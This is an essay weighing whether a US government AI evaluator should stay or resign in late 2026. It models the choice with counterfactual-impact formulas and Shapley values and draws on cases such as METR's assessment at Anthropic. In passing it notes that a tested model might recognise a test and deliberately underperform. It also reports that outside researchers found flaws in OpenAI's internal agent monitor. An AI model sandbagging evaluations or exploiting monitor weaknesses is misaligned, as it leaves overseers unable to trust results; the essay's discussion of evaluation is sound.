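**Running tests** is the easiest task to hand over. By late 2026, AI agents can write most of the code, run a model through thousands of attempts and sort the results with little supervision. A few years earlier, this work took up much of an evaluator's week, and the office lost those hours when the evaluator left. The main obstacle now is access. The developer has to agree to any test of an unreleased model, and some tests involve classified information that the office cannot give to an outside contractor or enter into a company's AI system.

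**Designing tests** is harder. For biological weapons, an evaluator has to decide which steps are difficult for an amateur, write tasks that measure help with those steps, and choose a score that should cause alarm. AI systems can produce hundreds of variations on an existing task and find mistakes in a new one. They are much less reliable at judging which research is worth doing, and an office that leaves that judgment to them may end up with many tests for familiar dangers and none for new ones. Its test results would not reveal the gap.

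Contractors can build good tests too, and a company that specialises in hacking may build better ones than a government office. But somebody in the office still has to know what to ask for and whether the result is any good. If the last person who can do this leaves, the office may keep buying tests without being able to tell which ones work.

Interpreting results depends heavily on experience. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and the office issues a warning at 35%. A newcomer reports a score of 30%. An experienced evaluator remembers that the test software tends to crash on certain tasks, checks the records, and finds that it crashed on ten of the 28 failures. Excluding those ten, the model solved 12 of 30 tasks, or 40%, which is above the threshold. A low score can also mean that the model refused to help, had the wrong tools, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

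An AI system could find the crashes if someone asked it to read every record, and it may be more thorough than a tired person. But the system will often come from one of the companies under test, and it may share the tested model's blind spots or do the work poorly in a way that is hard to notice. The office needs someone who can check the AI's conclusions, so the evaluator's departure matters less if a colleague has worked on the same tests for a year or two and can do this.

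**Dealing with developers** takes time to hand over because it depends on trust. Developers' testing agreements are with CAISI itself, so they survive when an evaluator leaves. But the evaluator may know which engineer can fix a problem on a Sunday, or may have persuaded a developer to share a version of its model without the usual safeguards. Piper and Lewis found a drop in outside support, which suggests that partners hold back when they expect the person in charge to change. A colleague who already attends the meetings could take over fairly quickly. A contractor may have trouble because it also works for the developer's competitors.

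**Briefing decision-makers** partly involves turning a long technical report into two clear pages, which AI systems do well. The harder part is answering an official who asks how sure the evaluator is, or whether the model is dangerous enough to justify delaying its release. Officials give the answer more weight when it comes from someone who has been right before. A less expert colleague whom the leaders trust may do this better than the evaluator did, as long as that colleague still reports bad news.

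**Objecting inside the office** takes little time, so its loss is easy to overlook when an expert leaves. Suppose a manager wants to remove an alarming result from a report. A contractor who refuses may lose the next contract, and a colleague on probation may be fired. An AI system might point out that the result is missing, but the manager can ignore it, change its instructions or use another one. Unlike an official, it cannot resign, and nobody has to explain to a senator why they overruled it.

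How much the office loses here depends on how many other people would object. If four evaluators each had an independent 50% chance of speaking up, at least one would do so 94% of the time, and losing one evaluator would reduce this only to 88%. In an office with two such evaluators, losing one would reduce it from 75% to 50%. The real loss could be larger because people don't decide independently. Some colleagues will object only after someone else has, so if the evaluator who left usually spoke first, the others may now say nothing.

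## What an expert can do outside government

An evaluator who resigns can fairly easily continue work in their next job that needs only skill and access to a model, but they mostly can't continue work that also needs the authority of a public office.

### Which work can move

| Work | Possible outside government? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes | The developer decides how much access to give |
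| Research on better tests | Yes | Funding |
| Auditing a company's safety practices | Yes | The company may control what the auditor can publish |
| Public criticism | Yes | Duties to keep secrets continue after the job ends |
| Official findings | No | Only an agency can issue them |
| Work with classified information | Rarely | It needs a clearance and an agency willing to share |
| Formal advice on a government decision | Only by invitation | Outsiders often hear of the decision afterwards |
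| Control of public money | No | It belongs to the office |

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. A nonprofit with the same evidence about the models' hacking abilities could have asked for the controls, but it would have had no authority to impose them.

Leaving can also make some work easier. Evaluators at CAISI have been unable to publish findings about particular models since June 2026, while evaluators at universities and nonprofits can publish whatever their agreements with developers allow.

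### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, is the best recent example of what experts can do outside government. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

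METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The size of the increase is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

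The assessment gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had not. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just short of a doubling but thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

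The redactions limit what anyone else can do with these findings. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what Anthropic had removed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

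Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Outside work can also lead a company to fix something without any official's involvement. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported that they had found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents during a three-week exercise inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

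An evaluator who leaves government for METR would not necessarily have fewer resources. METR's *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times CAISI's annual budget, although they may cover several years. Most new groups could expect far less money.

### The new demand for auditors

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027.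 There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

METR's assessment suggests roughly how many people this might need. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over 11 weeks, or a little more than half a person-year. If each of the six companies commissioned four assessments of that size a year, they would need about 13 full-time evaluators. That would be a noticeable addition to a small field, since METR lists only 25 technical staff. The number could be much lower if the audits mostly involve checking paperwork.

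An evaluator leaving government now may therefore find auditing jobs that would otherwise go unfilled. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who checks whether the company meets its own standards may have no say in how strict they are. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, so audits that companies pay for will go to other organisations unless METR changes that practice.

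### When outside work needs someone inside

Some outside findings are of little use unless an official understands them. A university team might discover that a model can help with one step in making a biological weapon. The team may need classified information to judge whether that step is the hard one, so someone with a clearance has to recognise the finding's importance and take it to the people who can act.

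Suppose an outside group finds ten flaws a year that only the government can deal with. The government acts on four of them if an informed evaluator works in the office, and on only one otherwise. If the evaluator resigns and joins the group, the group might find 15 flaws a year, but the government would act on only one or two. This drop would not happen if someone else in the office could read the reports equally well.

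Officials benefit from outside experts too. In 2024 METR sent comments on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, and CAISI is now taking comments on its draft about evaluation methods. An official who agrees with an outside comment can cite it to argue for a change that managers might ignore if only a junior employee proposed it. Outsiders can also supply tools. METR (2026) released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it.

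An expert outside government can take their work to officials in other offices or other countries. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. METR also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office. An American evaluator whose own leaders would ignore them might still influence Congress or a foreign government.

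Outside experts can also prepare for a change of leadership. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who works at a British think tank, recommends drafting rules that have no chance today, so that they are ready if an accident or a new government revives interest. Whittlestone also suggests policies that genuinely serve other goals, such as preparing for AI-assisted attacks on power grids. A former official may be good at this work because they know which proposals an agency could carry out, but they would still need someone inside government to take up the draft.

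### Vaccine advice outside the CDC

In American public health, former officials and other experts have reproduced part of a government function. In April 2025, the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy launched the Vaccine Integrity Project because it feared federal vaccine advice would become unreliable. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, helped lead it. In June, Health Secretary Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines.

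By August the project had reviewed recent research on vaccines against Covid-19, flu and RSV, a common lung infection. It presented the results publicly, and medical societies could use them in their own recommendations. In December, California took on Susan Monarez and Debra Houry, who had left the CDC that summer, as advisers to a new public health network.

The experts could reproduce the evidence review quickly because most of the evidence was already published, but they could not reproduce its legal effects. Federal law links the official committee's recommendations to which vaccines private insurers must cover and which ones a federal programme buys for about half of American children. Insurers' main trade group promised to keep covering the existing list, but the promise was voluntary and ran only until the end of 2026.

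AI evaluators would find it harder than vaccine experts to advise from outside government, because anyone with a library subscription can read a vaccine trial, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. But fewer laws depend on CAISI's findings than on official vaccine advice, so experts who evaluate models already on the market lose less legal force by working outside government than vaccine advisers do.

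### Who the leaver displaces

Replaceability applies to the outside job too. If the evaluator takes a post that an auditing company had already advertised, the runner-up has to work elsewhere and may displace someone there. Suppose the runner-up, Ben, takes a university job that Chloe would otherwise have had, and Chloe goes back to ordinary software work. The table shows how many serious flaws each person finds in a year.

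| Step | If the evaluator takes the auditing job | If the evaluator does not | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing company | Evaluator finds 9 | Ben finds 7 | +2 |
| University laboratory | Ben finds 5 | Chloe finds 4 | +1 |
| Software company | Chloe finds 0 | Someone else finds 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | +3 |

The evaluator finds nine flaws, but the move adds only three, before subtracting whatever the government office loses. The gain depends heavily on where the chain ends. If Chloe instead joined a nonprofit that could not otherwise fill its vacancy, and found three flaws there, the gain would be six. It would be smaller if Ben used the university job to work on something the evaluator thinks unimportant. People further along a chain are less likely to share the evaluator's priorities.

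An evaluator who founds a team does not take anyone's job, so if the team finds six flaws in its first year, all six may be flaws that would otherwise have been missed. But if the donor would otherwise have funded an existing group that would have found four flaws, the gain is only two. The founder may also hire people away from useful jobs.

METR started as a team inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. Within three years it was examining Anthropic's internal data. METR is unusually successful, and many new groups never get that kind of access.

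Government experience can also make a former official harder to replace in an existing post outside government. Ben may be almost as good at finding flaws but not know which agency could act on them or how to write a page that a busy official will read. This experience was probably scarcer among job candidates before 2025. Thousands of scientists have left the government since then, so outside employers have more former officials to choose from, although few of them have tested advanced AI models.

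### Resigning in public

An official can also alert people to a problem by resigning. In their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten said publicly that they were leaving over a disagreement. The rest left quietly, including many who had objected in private. Those who protested publicly were much less likely to hold high federal office again.

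Weisband and Franck contrasted American officials with British ministers, who usually keep a seat in Parliament after resigning, can explain the decision there, and have a reasonable chance of returning to government. American officials had no comparable position, and they tended to go back to law firms and companies that valued loyalty to the team. An AI evaluator who resigns in protest may face a smaller penalty, because a nonprofit or university might admire the protest, but the officials Weisband and Franck studied were much more senior and the evidence is over 50 years old.

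Publicity can occasionally change a decision. In October 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The public reaction helped force President Nixon to accept a new prosecutor and hand over secret recordings. Richardson also escaped the usual penalty for resigning and was back in the cabinet by 1976.

The resignations at the CDC in August 2025 achieved less. Three weeks later, Monarez and Houry testified to a Senate committee about what had happened, giving senators and the public details that might otherwise have stayed inside the agency. But Kennedy kept his job, and the government went on changing its vaccine policy.

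People take a protest seriously partly because the official has given up a job to make it. An official who leaves quietly also gives up the job, but outsiders learn almost nothing from it because it looks like any other career move. When Chris Fall left CAISI without giving a reason, journalists had no disagreement to report and Congress had no particular complaint to investigate.

An unknown evaluator who resigns would attract much less attention than an attorney general. The evaluator's best chance of being noticed is probably to resign with colleagues or to describe a specific event, such as a manager deleting a result from a report, but they cannot reveal classified information or a company's trade secrets. A protest may also make leaders more suspicious of the colleagues who remain. Officials can report a serious danger to Congress or an inspector general without resigning. The law forbids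 retaliation against officials who do this, but may not prevent it in practice.

### What leaving costs

Under conflict-of-interest rules, an evaluator who is negotiating for a job with a company must stop working on matters that affect its finances, which would normally include tests of its models. After leaving, the evaluator can never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally worked on. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their former agency.

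Under these rules, a former evaluator can still test models, publish research, criticise the government and usually advise a new employer behind the scenes. The rules also make an exception for passing on scientific and technical information, if the agency's procedures allow it. They would be most restrictive for an evaluator who had negotiated CAISI's agreement with a developer and then wanted to argue about that agreement on the developer's behalf.

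Nonprofits also have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

Dependence on access is harder to manage with a policy. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. So far, it does not seem to have lost access because of its criticism. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices three months later. But companies can stop cooperating whenever they like, and a smaller group might soften a report to avoid that.

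Groups that are independent of companies usually depend on donors. METR has many, including foundations and the British institute, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. A new group might rely on one or two donors and have to close or change direction if one lost interest.

A former official's knowledge of government also goes out of date. General skills, such as briefing a senior official, last for years, but knowledge of who really makes decisions may last only months, especially at a centre as unsettled as CAISI. Former colleagues can help fill the gaps, but fewer of them will still be in government each year.

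### Coming back

A career civil servant who plans to return to government can improve their chances by completing three years of qualifying service before leaving. They can then generally apply for federal jobs without competing against the public. This does not guarantee an offer, and under the current rules the hiring committee would still have to approve the post.

An evaluator could also go on loan to a university or an eligible nonprofit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which also lets universities lend experts to the government. The loan could last up to two years, and the evaluator would keep their federal job in exchange for a promise to serve in government for at least as long afterwards. The agency has to agree. Leaders who want the evaluator gone might prefer a resignation, though some might welcome a loan because it would remove a critic temporarily.

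The Burns case suggests that an evaluator who hopes to return to government under the same leaders would be safer working at a university than at Anthropic, though a later administration might see experience at an AI company as an advantage.

The next presidential inauguration is in January 2029, so an evaluator who resigned in December 2026 would have been away for just over two years by then. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its AI expertise now. If a future government does so, people who have done the work would be obvious candidates, and they might return to more senior posts than they left. But they would have to be willing to return, probably for less money, and the new leaders might first have to recreate the office.

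## Estimating the value of staying against leaving

If an evaluator stays in government, the office keeps their work, and someone else may do the outside job they turned down. If they leave, the outside employer gains their work, and the government post goes to a successor or a stand-in, or stays empty. To compare the two options, the evaluator has to estimate how much useful work would get done in each job with and without them.

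### The formula

The inside gain is what the evaluator would produce by staying, minus what the post would produce if they left. Nobody knows in advance what will happen to the post, so the second amount is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The outside gain is what the evaluator would produce in the new job, minus what would have happened there anyway. Staying is better if the inside gain is larger.

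In symbols, the evaluator should stay if

S − (p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ) > W − A

S is the evaluator's output if they stay, and W is their output in the new job. Each p is the probability of one outcome for the post, and the V next to it is the post's output in that case. A is what the outside employer would have achieved without them. The marginal value of staying is the inside gain, on the left side, minus the outside gain, on the right.

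All the amounts must cover the same period and use the same unit, which might be one serious flaw found and fixed. If developers fix only half the flaws that an outside group reports, ten reported flaws count as five units. A successor who does harm has negative output. The formula leaves out pay, stress and conscience, which the evaluator can weigh separately.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe any real office. An evaluator could produce 10 units a month, but the leaders allow only 4. Over 24 months, staying yields 96 units. If the evaluator resigns, one of four things happens to the post:

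| What happens to the post | Probability | Output over 24 months | Probability × output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody covers the work | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| A colleague covers it at 1.5 units a month | 25% | 36 | 9.0 |
| A less expert hire starts after 8 months at 2 a month | 30% | 32 | 9.6 |
| A comparable expert starts after 6 months at 4 a month | 10% | 72 | 7.2 |
| Expected total | 100% | | 25.8 |

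The inside gain is 96 − 25.8 = 70.2 units. The colleague's 1.5 units a month is net of the work they have to drop.

The outside job starts after three months. The evaluator would produce 5 units a month there, or 105 over 21 months, while the next candidate would have produced 63. Taking the job therefore adds 42 units, which is 28.2 fewer than staying adds.

An evaluator who compared only their own output would have left, because 105 is more than 96. The leaders also prevent 6 units a month, or 144 over two years. The evaluator might have resented this, but it is not a reason to resign, because the office loses those units whether the evaluator stays or goes. The loss affects the decision only if the leaders might later lift the restrictions.

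The expected total of 25.8 is an average over four outcomes. Staying gains 96 units if nobody covers the work, and 60 and 64 in the two middle outcomes, all of which exceed 42. The evaluator would have done better to leave only if a comparable expert takes over, in which case staying gains 24. The exact probabilities therefore matter less than whether a comparable expert is likely to take over.

### What would reverse the answer

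| Change to the example | Inside gain | Outside gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 42 | Stay, by 28.2 |
| The outside job would not otherwise exist | 70.2 | 105 | Leave, by 34.8 |
| Leaders allow only 2 units a month | 22.2 | 42 | Leave, by 19.8 |
| The less expert hire does harm at 2 units a month | 89.4 | 42 | Stay, by 47.4 |
| The hire does harm and the outside job would not otherwise exist | 89.4 | 105 | Leave, by 15.6 |

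**The outside job** has the largest effect. If the evaluator founds a team that nobody else would have founded, all 105 units count as gain, and leaving is clearly better. Usually the evaluator won't know whether the employer could find someone else. In the example, leaving becomes better once the chance that the job would otherwise stay empty exceeds about 45%. This calculation also ignores what the next candidate does instead. If that person's move to another job adds more than about 1.3 units a month, after accounting for the rest of the displacement chain, that alone makes leaving better.

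The unit of measurement can also change the answer. If the evaluator founds a team, leaving is better only if a unit of outside work is worth at least two-thirds of a unit of government work (70.2 ÷ 105). An evaluator who counts every published report as equal to a decision that the government changed could easily misjudge which option is better.

With the original outside gain of 42, staying breaks even if the evaluator has enough **freedom to work** to produce 42 + 25.8 = 67.8 units over 24 months, or about 2.8 a month.

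The break-even point of 2.8 units a month assumes that tighter restrictions would affect only this evaluator. If the leaders restricted the work itself, each possible successor would produce less too. Cutting everyone's output in proportion lowers the break-even point to about 2.4. An evaluator whom the leaders personally distrust should therefore leave sooner than one whose whole office is restricted, because the distrusted evaluator's successor could achieve more.

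**The successor** matters less than one might expect. With the original outside job, leaving becomes better only if the chance of a comparable expert taking over rises from 10% to about 65%. A harmful successor raises the inside gain from 70.2 to 89.4 units, which is still less than the 105 units from a new team. Staying would beat the new team only if the successor did more than 5 units of harm a month, which is more than the good the evaluator currently does.

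An evaluator who is unsure about a number can use a range. *Quantifying the impact of grantmaking career paths*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, uses ranges to estimate the impact of grantmakers, who decide which projects a charitable funder supports. It assumes that the person hired is on average 1.2 times as skilled as their replacement, but allows for the replacement being better. It also assumes that only about 13% of grants need deliberation, because any competent grantmaker would make the same choice on the rest.

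The second assumption is a useful warning for an evaluator. If a less expert colleague would run most of the same tests and reach the same conclusions, the gap between their output and the evaluator's may be much smaller than their skills suggest. The gap may be larger than their skills suggest if the evaluator spends their time on tests that nobody else would think of running. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* suggests that people can make themselves less replaceable by using a job differently from the norm, as a journalist does by spending 10% of their time on important topics that others in the job would ignore. An evaluator who stays could do the same with a neglected danger, if the leaders allow it.

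### The risk of losing the job anyway

The example assumes that an evaluator who stays can keep the post for 24 months. In 2026 that became less certain for some officials. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*, reported on 3 June that close to 8,000 federal workers, about a sixth of the number OPM had expected, would move into Schedule Policy/Career and become easier to fire. Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, adds that agencies had one week to reclassify the jobs. An evaluator whose post was not reclassified in June could therefore lose protection later with little warning.

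Employees outside that category are still at risk. Weeks later, OPM issued final rules that let it remove employees across the government over their conduct or suitability for federal work. The rules also close off most routes of appeal, according to *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* (Wagner, 2026).

Staying may be better even for someone who will probably be dismissed, because dismissal mostly delays the consequences of leaving. Suppose the leaders are certain to dismiss the evaluator after 12 months, and the outside job will still be available then. By staying for the year, the evaluator adds 31.5 units to what the office produces over the full 24 months, but loses 24 units of outside gain by starting the outside job a year late. Staying is therefore better by 7.5 units.

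If the outside offer will not last, an evaluator who stays gives up the whole outside gain of 42, and leaving now is better by 10.5 units. If dismissal after a year is possible but not certain, leaving is better when the probability of dismissal exceeds about 73%. Before resigning to avoid dismissal, the evaluator should therefore find out how long the offer will stay open and consider whether a dismissal would look bad to future employers. A nonprofit might not care that hostile leaders fired someone, but a finding of misconduct could cause trouble even if it was unfair.

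### The value of waiting

An evaluator can put off resigning until next month, but may never get the post back after leaving. Economists have studied the same problem in business. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a firm that could build a factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability.

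At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The freedom to wait is worth the $86 difference, even though the firm gives up the first year's sales. A firm that ignored this freedom would build immediately at any cost below $1,100, but it should do so only below $642. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports simulations in which, under quite ordinary conditions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

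The same reasoning can apply to a resignation. Suppose the leaders allow the evaluator only 2.5 units a month, which is below the break-even point. In six months they will settle a dispute over the office's future, and they are then equally likely to allow 5 units a month or nothing. The chances for the vacated post and the outside job are the same as before.

| Plan | Expected total over 24 months |
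|---|---|
| Stay whatever happens | 60.0 |
| Leave now | 67.8 |
| Wait six months, then leave only if the news is bad | 83.8 |

Leaving now yields 67.8 units, made up of the 25.8 expected from the post and the outside gain of 42. An evaluator who waits produces 15 units in the first six months. If the news is good, they stay and produce 90 more. If it is bad, they leave, and the post and the outside job together yield 47.6. Adding the average of these two results to the first 15 units gives 83.8. Waiting therefore beats leaving now by 16 units, although leaving now looked better than staying.

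This advantage also depends on the outside offer. If the offer lapses and nothing replaces it, the plan to wait yields 68.8 units, barely more than leaving now. An evaluator with one exceptional offer has much less reason to wait than someone whose skills are in constant demand.

Waiting is also valuable only if the evaluator will learn something. If the leaders have already made up their minds and nothing is due to change, another six months in the post will probably reveal very little. Pindyck makes the related point that the less time a firm has to delay, and the more delay costs, the less irreversibility should affect its decision.

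### Congress, the next president and AI timelines

A new Congress meets in January 2027, so an evaluator considering resignation in December 2026 could soon learn more. Its committees can hold hearings, ask why CAISI stopped publishing evaluations, and propose more funding. Hearings could start within weeks, but a new law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Suppose the evaluator could found a new team, so leaving now would be better than staying by 34.8 units. The team loses 5 units for each month of delay, but the office gains about 2.6, which is the evaluator's 4 units minus the roughly 1.4 that the post would have produced without them. The net loss is about 2.4 units a month, or 9.5 over the four months to April. If Congress persuaded the leaders to allow 8 units a month for the remaining 20 months, staying would then be better than leaving by 54.7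 units. Waiting until April is therefore worthwhile if the chance of this is above about 17%.

President Trump has commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to a White House statement relayed by ABC News. If the report takes the risks seriously, it might give evaluators more freedom, but it is unclear when it will appear or whether anyone will act on it.

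The next presidential term begins in January 2029, about 25 months after December 2026 and just beyond the period in the example. An evaluator who is still in the job then could be very useful to a new government that wanted to rebuild the office. If the evaluator has a 3% chance each month of losing the job or giving up, the chance of still being there is about 47%. If someone who resigned would have a 20% chance of being back in government by then, staying raises the chance of being available by about 27 percentage points. The value of being there in 2029, multiplied by 27%, should therefore be added to the inside gain.

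Length of service affects the chance of return. According to OPM's *Reinstatement* page, former career staff can reapply at any time without competing against the public if they completed three years of qualifying service or have veterans' preference, a federal hiring advantage for some former members of the military. For most others, the regulation on FindLaw sets a limit of three years after leaving, which some kinds of temporary federal work can extend. An evaluator who resigned in December 2026 after two years of service would normally have until December 2029, less than a year into the next presidential term. One who was a few months short of three years would have a good reason to stay until reaching that mark.

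Beliefs about how fast AI will advance can matter more than any of these dates. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within a year should give little weight to 2029 and more weight to the time lost in changing jobs. In the example, the new team does nothing for its first three months, and a new hire fills the evaluator's old post only after six or eight months. If only the first nine months count, the inside gain is 30.8 units and the gain from the new team is 30, so staying is about as good as leaving, although leaving was far better over 24 months.

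Short timelines do not always favour staying, however. If the evaluator expects the crucial period to begin in a year and last for a year, the delays from moving early will be over by then, and the choice depends on how much they could do each month once it starts. In the example, joining the new team would add 5 units a month during that year and staying in government would add about 2.6, so moving early would be better.

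### When two experts might both leave

The calculations so far treat everyone else's choices as fixed, which can make them badly wrong for a small office where several people are thinking of leaving. Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Raj, run a testing programme worth 100 units, and either of them could keep it going alone. Ana adds nothing by staying while Raj is there, because the programme would survive without her, but she adds all 100 units once he has left. The same is true of Raj.

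If each can gain 42 units in a different outside job and assumes that the other will stay, both resign and the programme ends. Resigning would have been the right choice for either one if the other had stayed.

Ana therefore needs to estimate the chance that Raj will leave. If it is 20%, staying is worth 20 units to her, less than the outside gain of 42. If it is 60%, staying is worth 60. She should stay if the chance is above 42%. Better still, she could ask him. Together they can compare the totals for the programme and the outside jobs:

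| Choice | Either can run the programme | The programme needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 100 | 100 |
| One leaves | 142 | 42 |
| Both leave | 84 | 84 |

If either can run the programme alone, exactly one of them should leave, and they can decide who by comparing their outside offers. If the programme needs both, perhaps because Ana understands the biology and Raj writes the software, they should both stay. But if Raj has already gone, Ana should leave too, since she can't keep the programme running without him.

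The Shapley value is another way to measure what each person contributes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and it became a central idea in the theory of how groups cooperate (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008). It assumes that people join a group one at a time, and averages how much each person adds on joining over every possible order. Whichever of Ana and Raj joins first adds 100, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore averages 50, or half of the programme's value.

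*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that people trying to do good should measure their impact by its Shapley value instead of counterfactually. In one example, Newton and Leibniz invent calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, which seems absurd as a judgement of what they achieved. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

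Another of his examples shows how counterfactual reasoning can keep people together for too long. Two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate one worth 10. If both back the joint project, each can correctly say that withdrawing would lose 15 units and gain only 10, so neither withdraws, although separate projects would be worth 20 in total. Shapley values would reveal the problem, because each donor gets 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one. The same counterfactual reasoning could keep two evaluators in a weak office.

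*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a blog post, goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations where people cooperate. That seems too strong. If one donor has already paid toward the joint project and cannot take the money back, the other can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. Comparing Shapley values, 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the alternative, would lead the second donor to choose the alternative, which adds less. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the calculation should treat the first payment as given. This is reasonable, but with only one person left to decide, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact.

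The Shapley value has a more basic weakness as a guide to resigning. It gives Ana and Raj 50 each whether the programme needs both of them or either could run it alone, even though both should stay if it needs both and one should leave if it doesn't.

The right figure therefore depends on the decision:

- **Ana knows what Raj will do.** She should use her counterfactual impact, which is 0 or 100.
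- **She doesn't know.** She should weight those two figures by the chance that he will leave.
- **They are deciding together.** They should compare the totals for every combination of choices.
- **Someone else wants to share out credit.** A donor who wanted to reward them for keeping the programme alive could use the Shapley value. Counterfactual impact would give both of them nothing if either was enough.

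The people who create a job deserve some of the credit for the work done in it. Sempere considers an organisation with one post worth 100 units and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Under the Shapley value, the organisation gets 75 units of credit and each applicant about 8.3. By the same logic, much of the credit for an easily replaced evaluator's work belongs to whoever set up the office and paid for it.

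### How to gather the numbers

The evaluator should start with their manager, but asking "What would you do if I left?" may be risky under hostile leaders. It is safer to ask whether anyone has requested a replacement for a post that is already vacant, whether the request reached the hiring committee, and how long it has been there. The evaluator can also ask who would run their tests during a long absence, since any well-run office needs to know this. A friendly answer does not mean a replacement is likely, because a manager may sincerely intend to hire a successor and still fail to get approval.

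Past departures are often a better guide than plans. The evaluator can list everyone who has left the office under the current leaders and note whether anyone replaced them, how long it took, and what happened to their work. With so few cases, the raw proportion can mislead. If one of the last five posts was refilled, a simple correction is to add one refilled post and one unfilled post to the count, which gives 2 out of 7, or about 29%. Government-wide hiring figures can serve as a check, but similar posts in the same office are better evidence.

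Some work is more likely to lapse if the evaluator leaves than the job description suggests, especially projects the evaluator created. A commenter on *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* thought such projects could be a civil servant's most useful work. There may be nobody else who knows how to do them or would notice if they stopped. The evaluator should estimate what would happen to these projects separately from the duties that any successor would inherit.

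Next, the evaluator can ask two or three trusted colleagues to estimate how much of the work would continue. Each should write down an answer before hearing the others, because people tend to move towards the first number they hear. Ideally, one of them has already left the office and knows what happened to their own projects. If the answers are 10, 30 and 70 units, the evaluator can use the middle one and check whether either of the others would change the decision. In the worked example, 10 and 30 both favour staying, but 70 favours leaving. The evaluator should then ask the colleague who answered 70 why they are so optimistic, since they may know of a good candidate.

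Colleagues can also review the evaluator's work from the past year and mark what another competent person would have done differently. This may be uncomfortable, but it is more reliable than asking evaluators to judge their own importance, which they can exaggerate because they want to stay or play down because they have a better-paid offer.

For the outside job, the evaluator can ask the employer what it would do without them, as 80,000 Hours advises. They can also ask whether there is a second candidate and what the funder would otherwise do with the money. These conversations should come after those inside government, because an evaluator who starts negotiating with an AI company must stop working on matters that affect that company.

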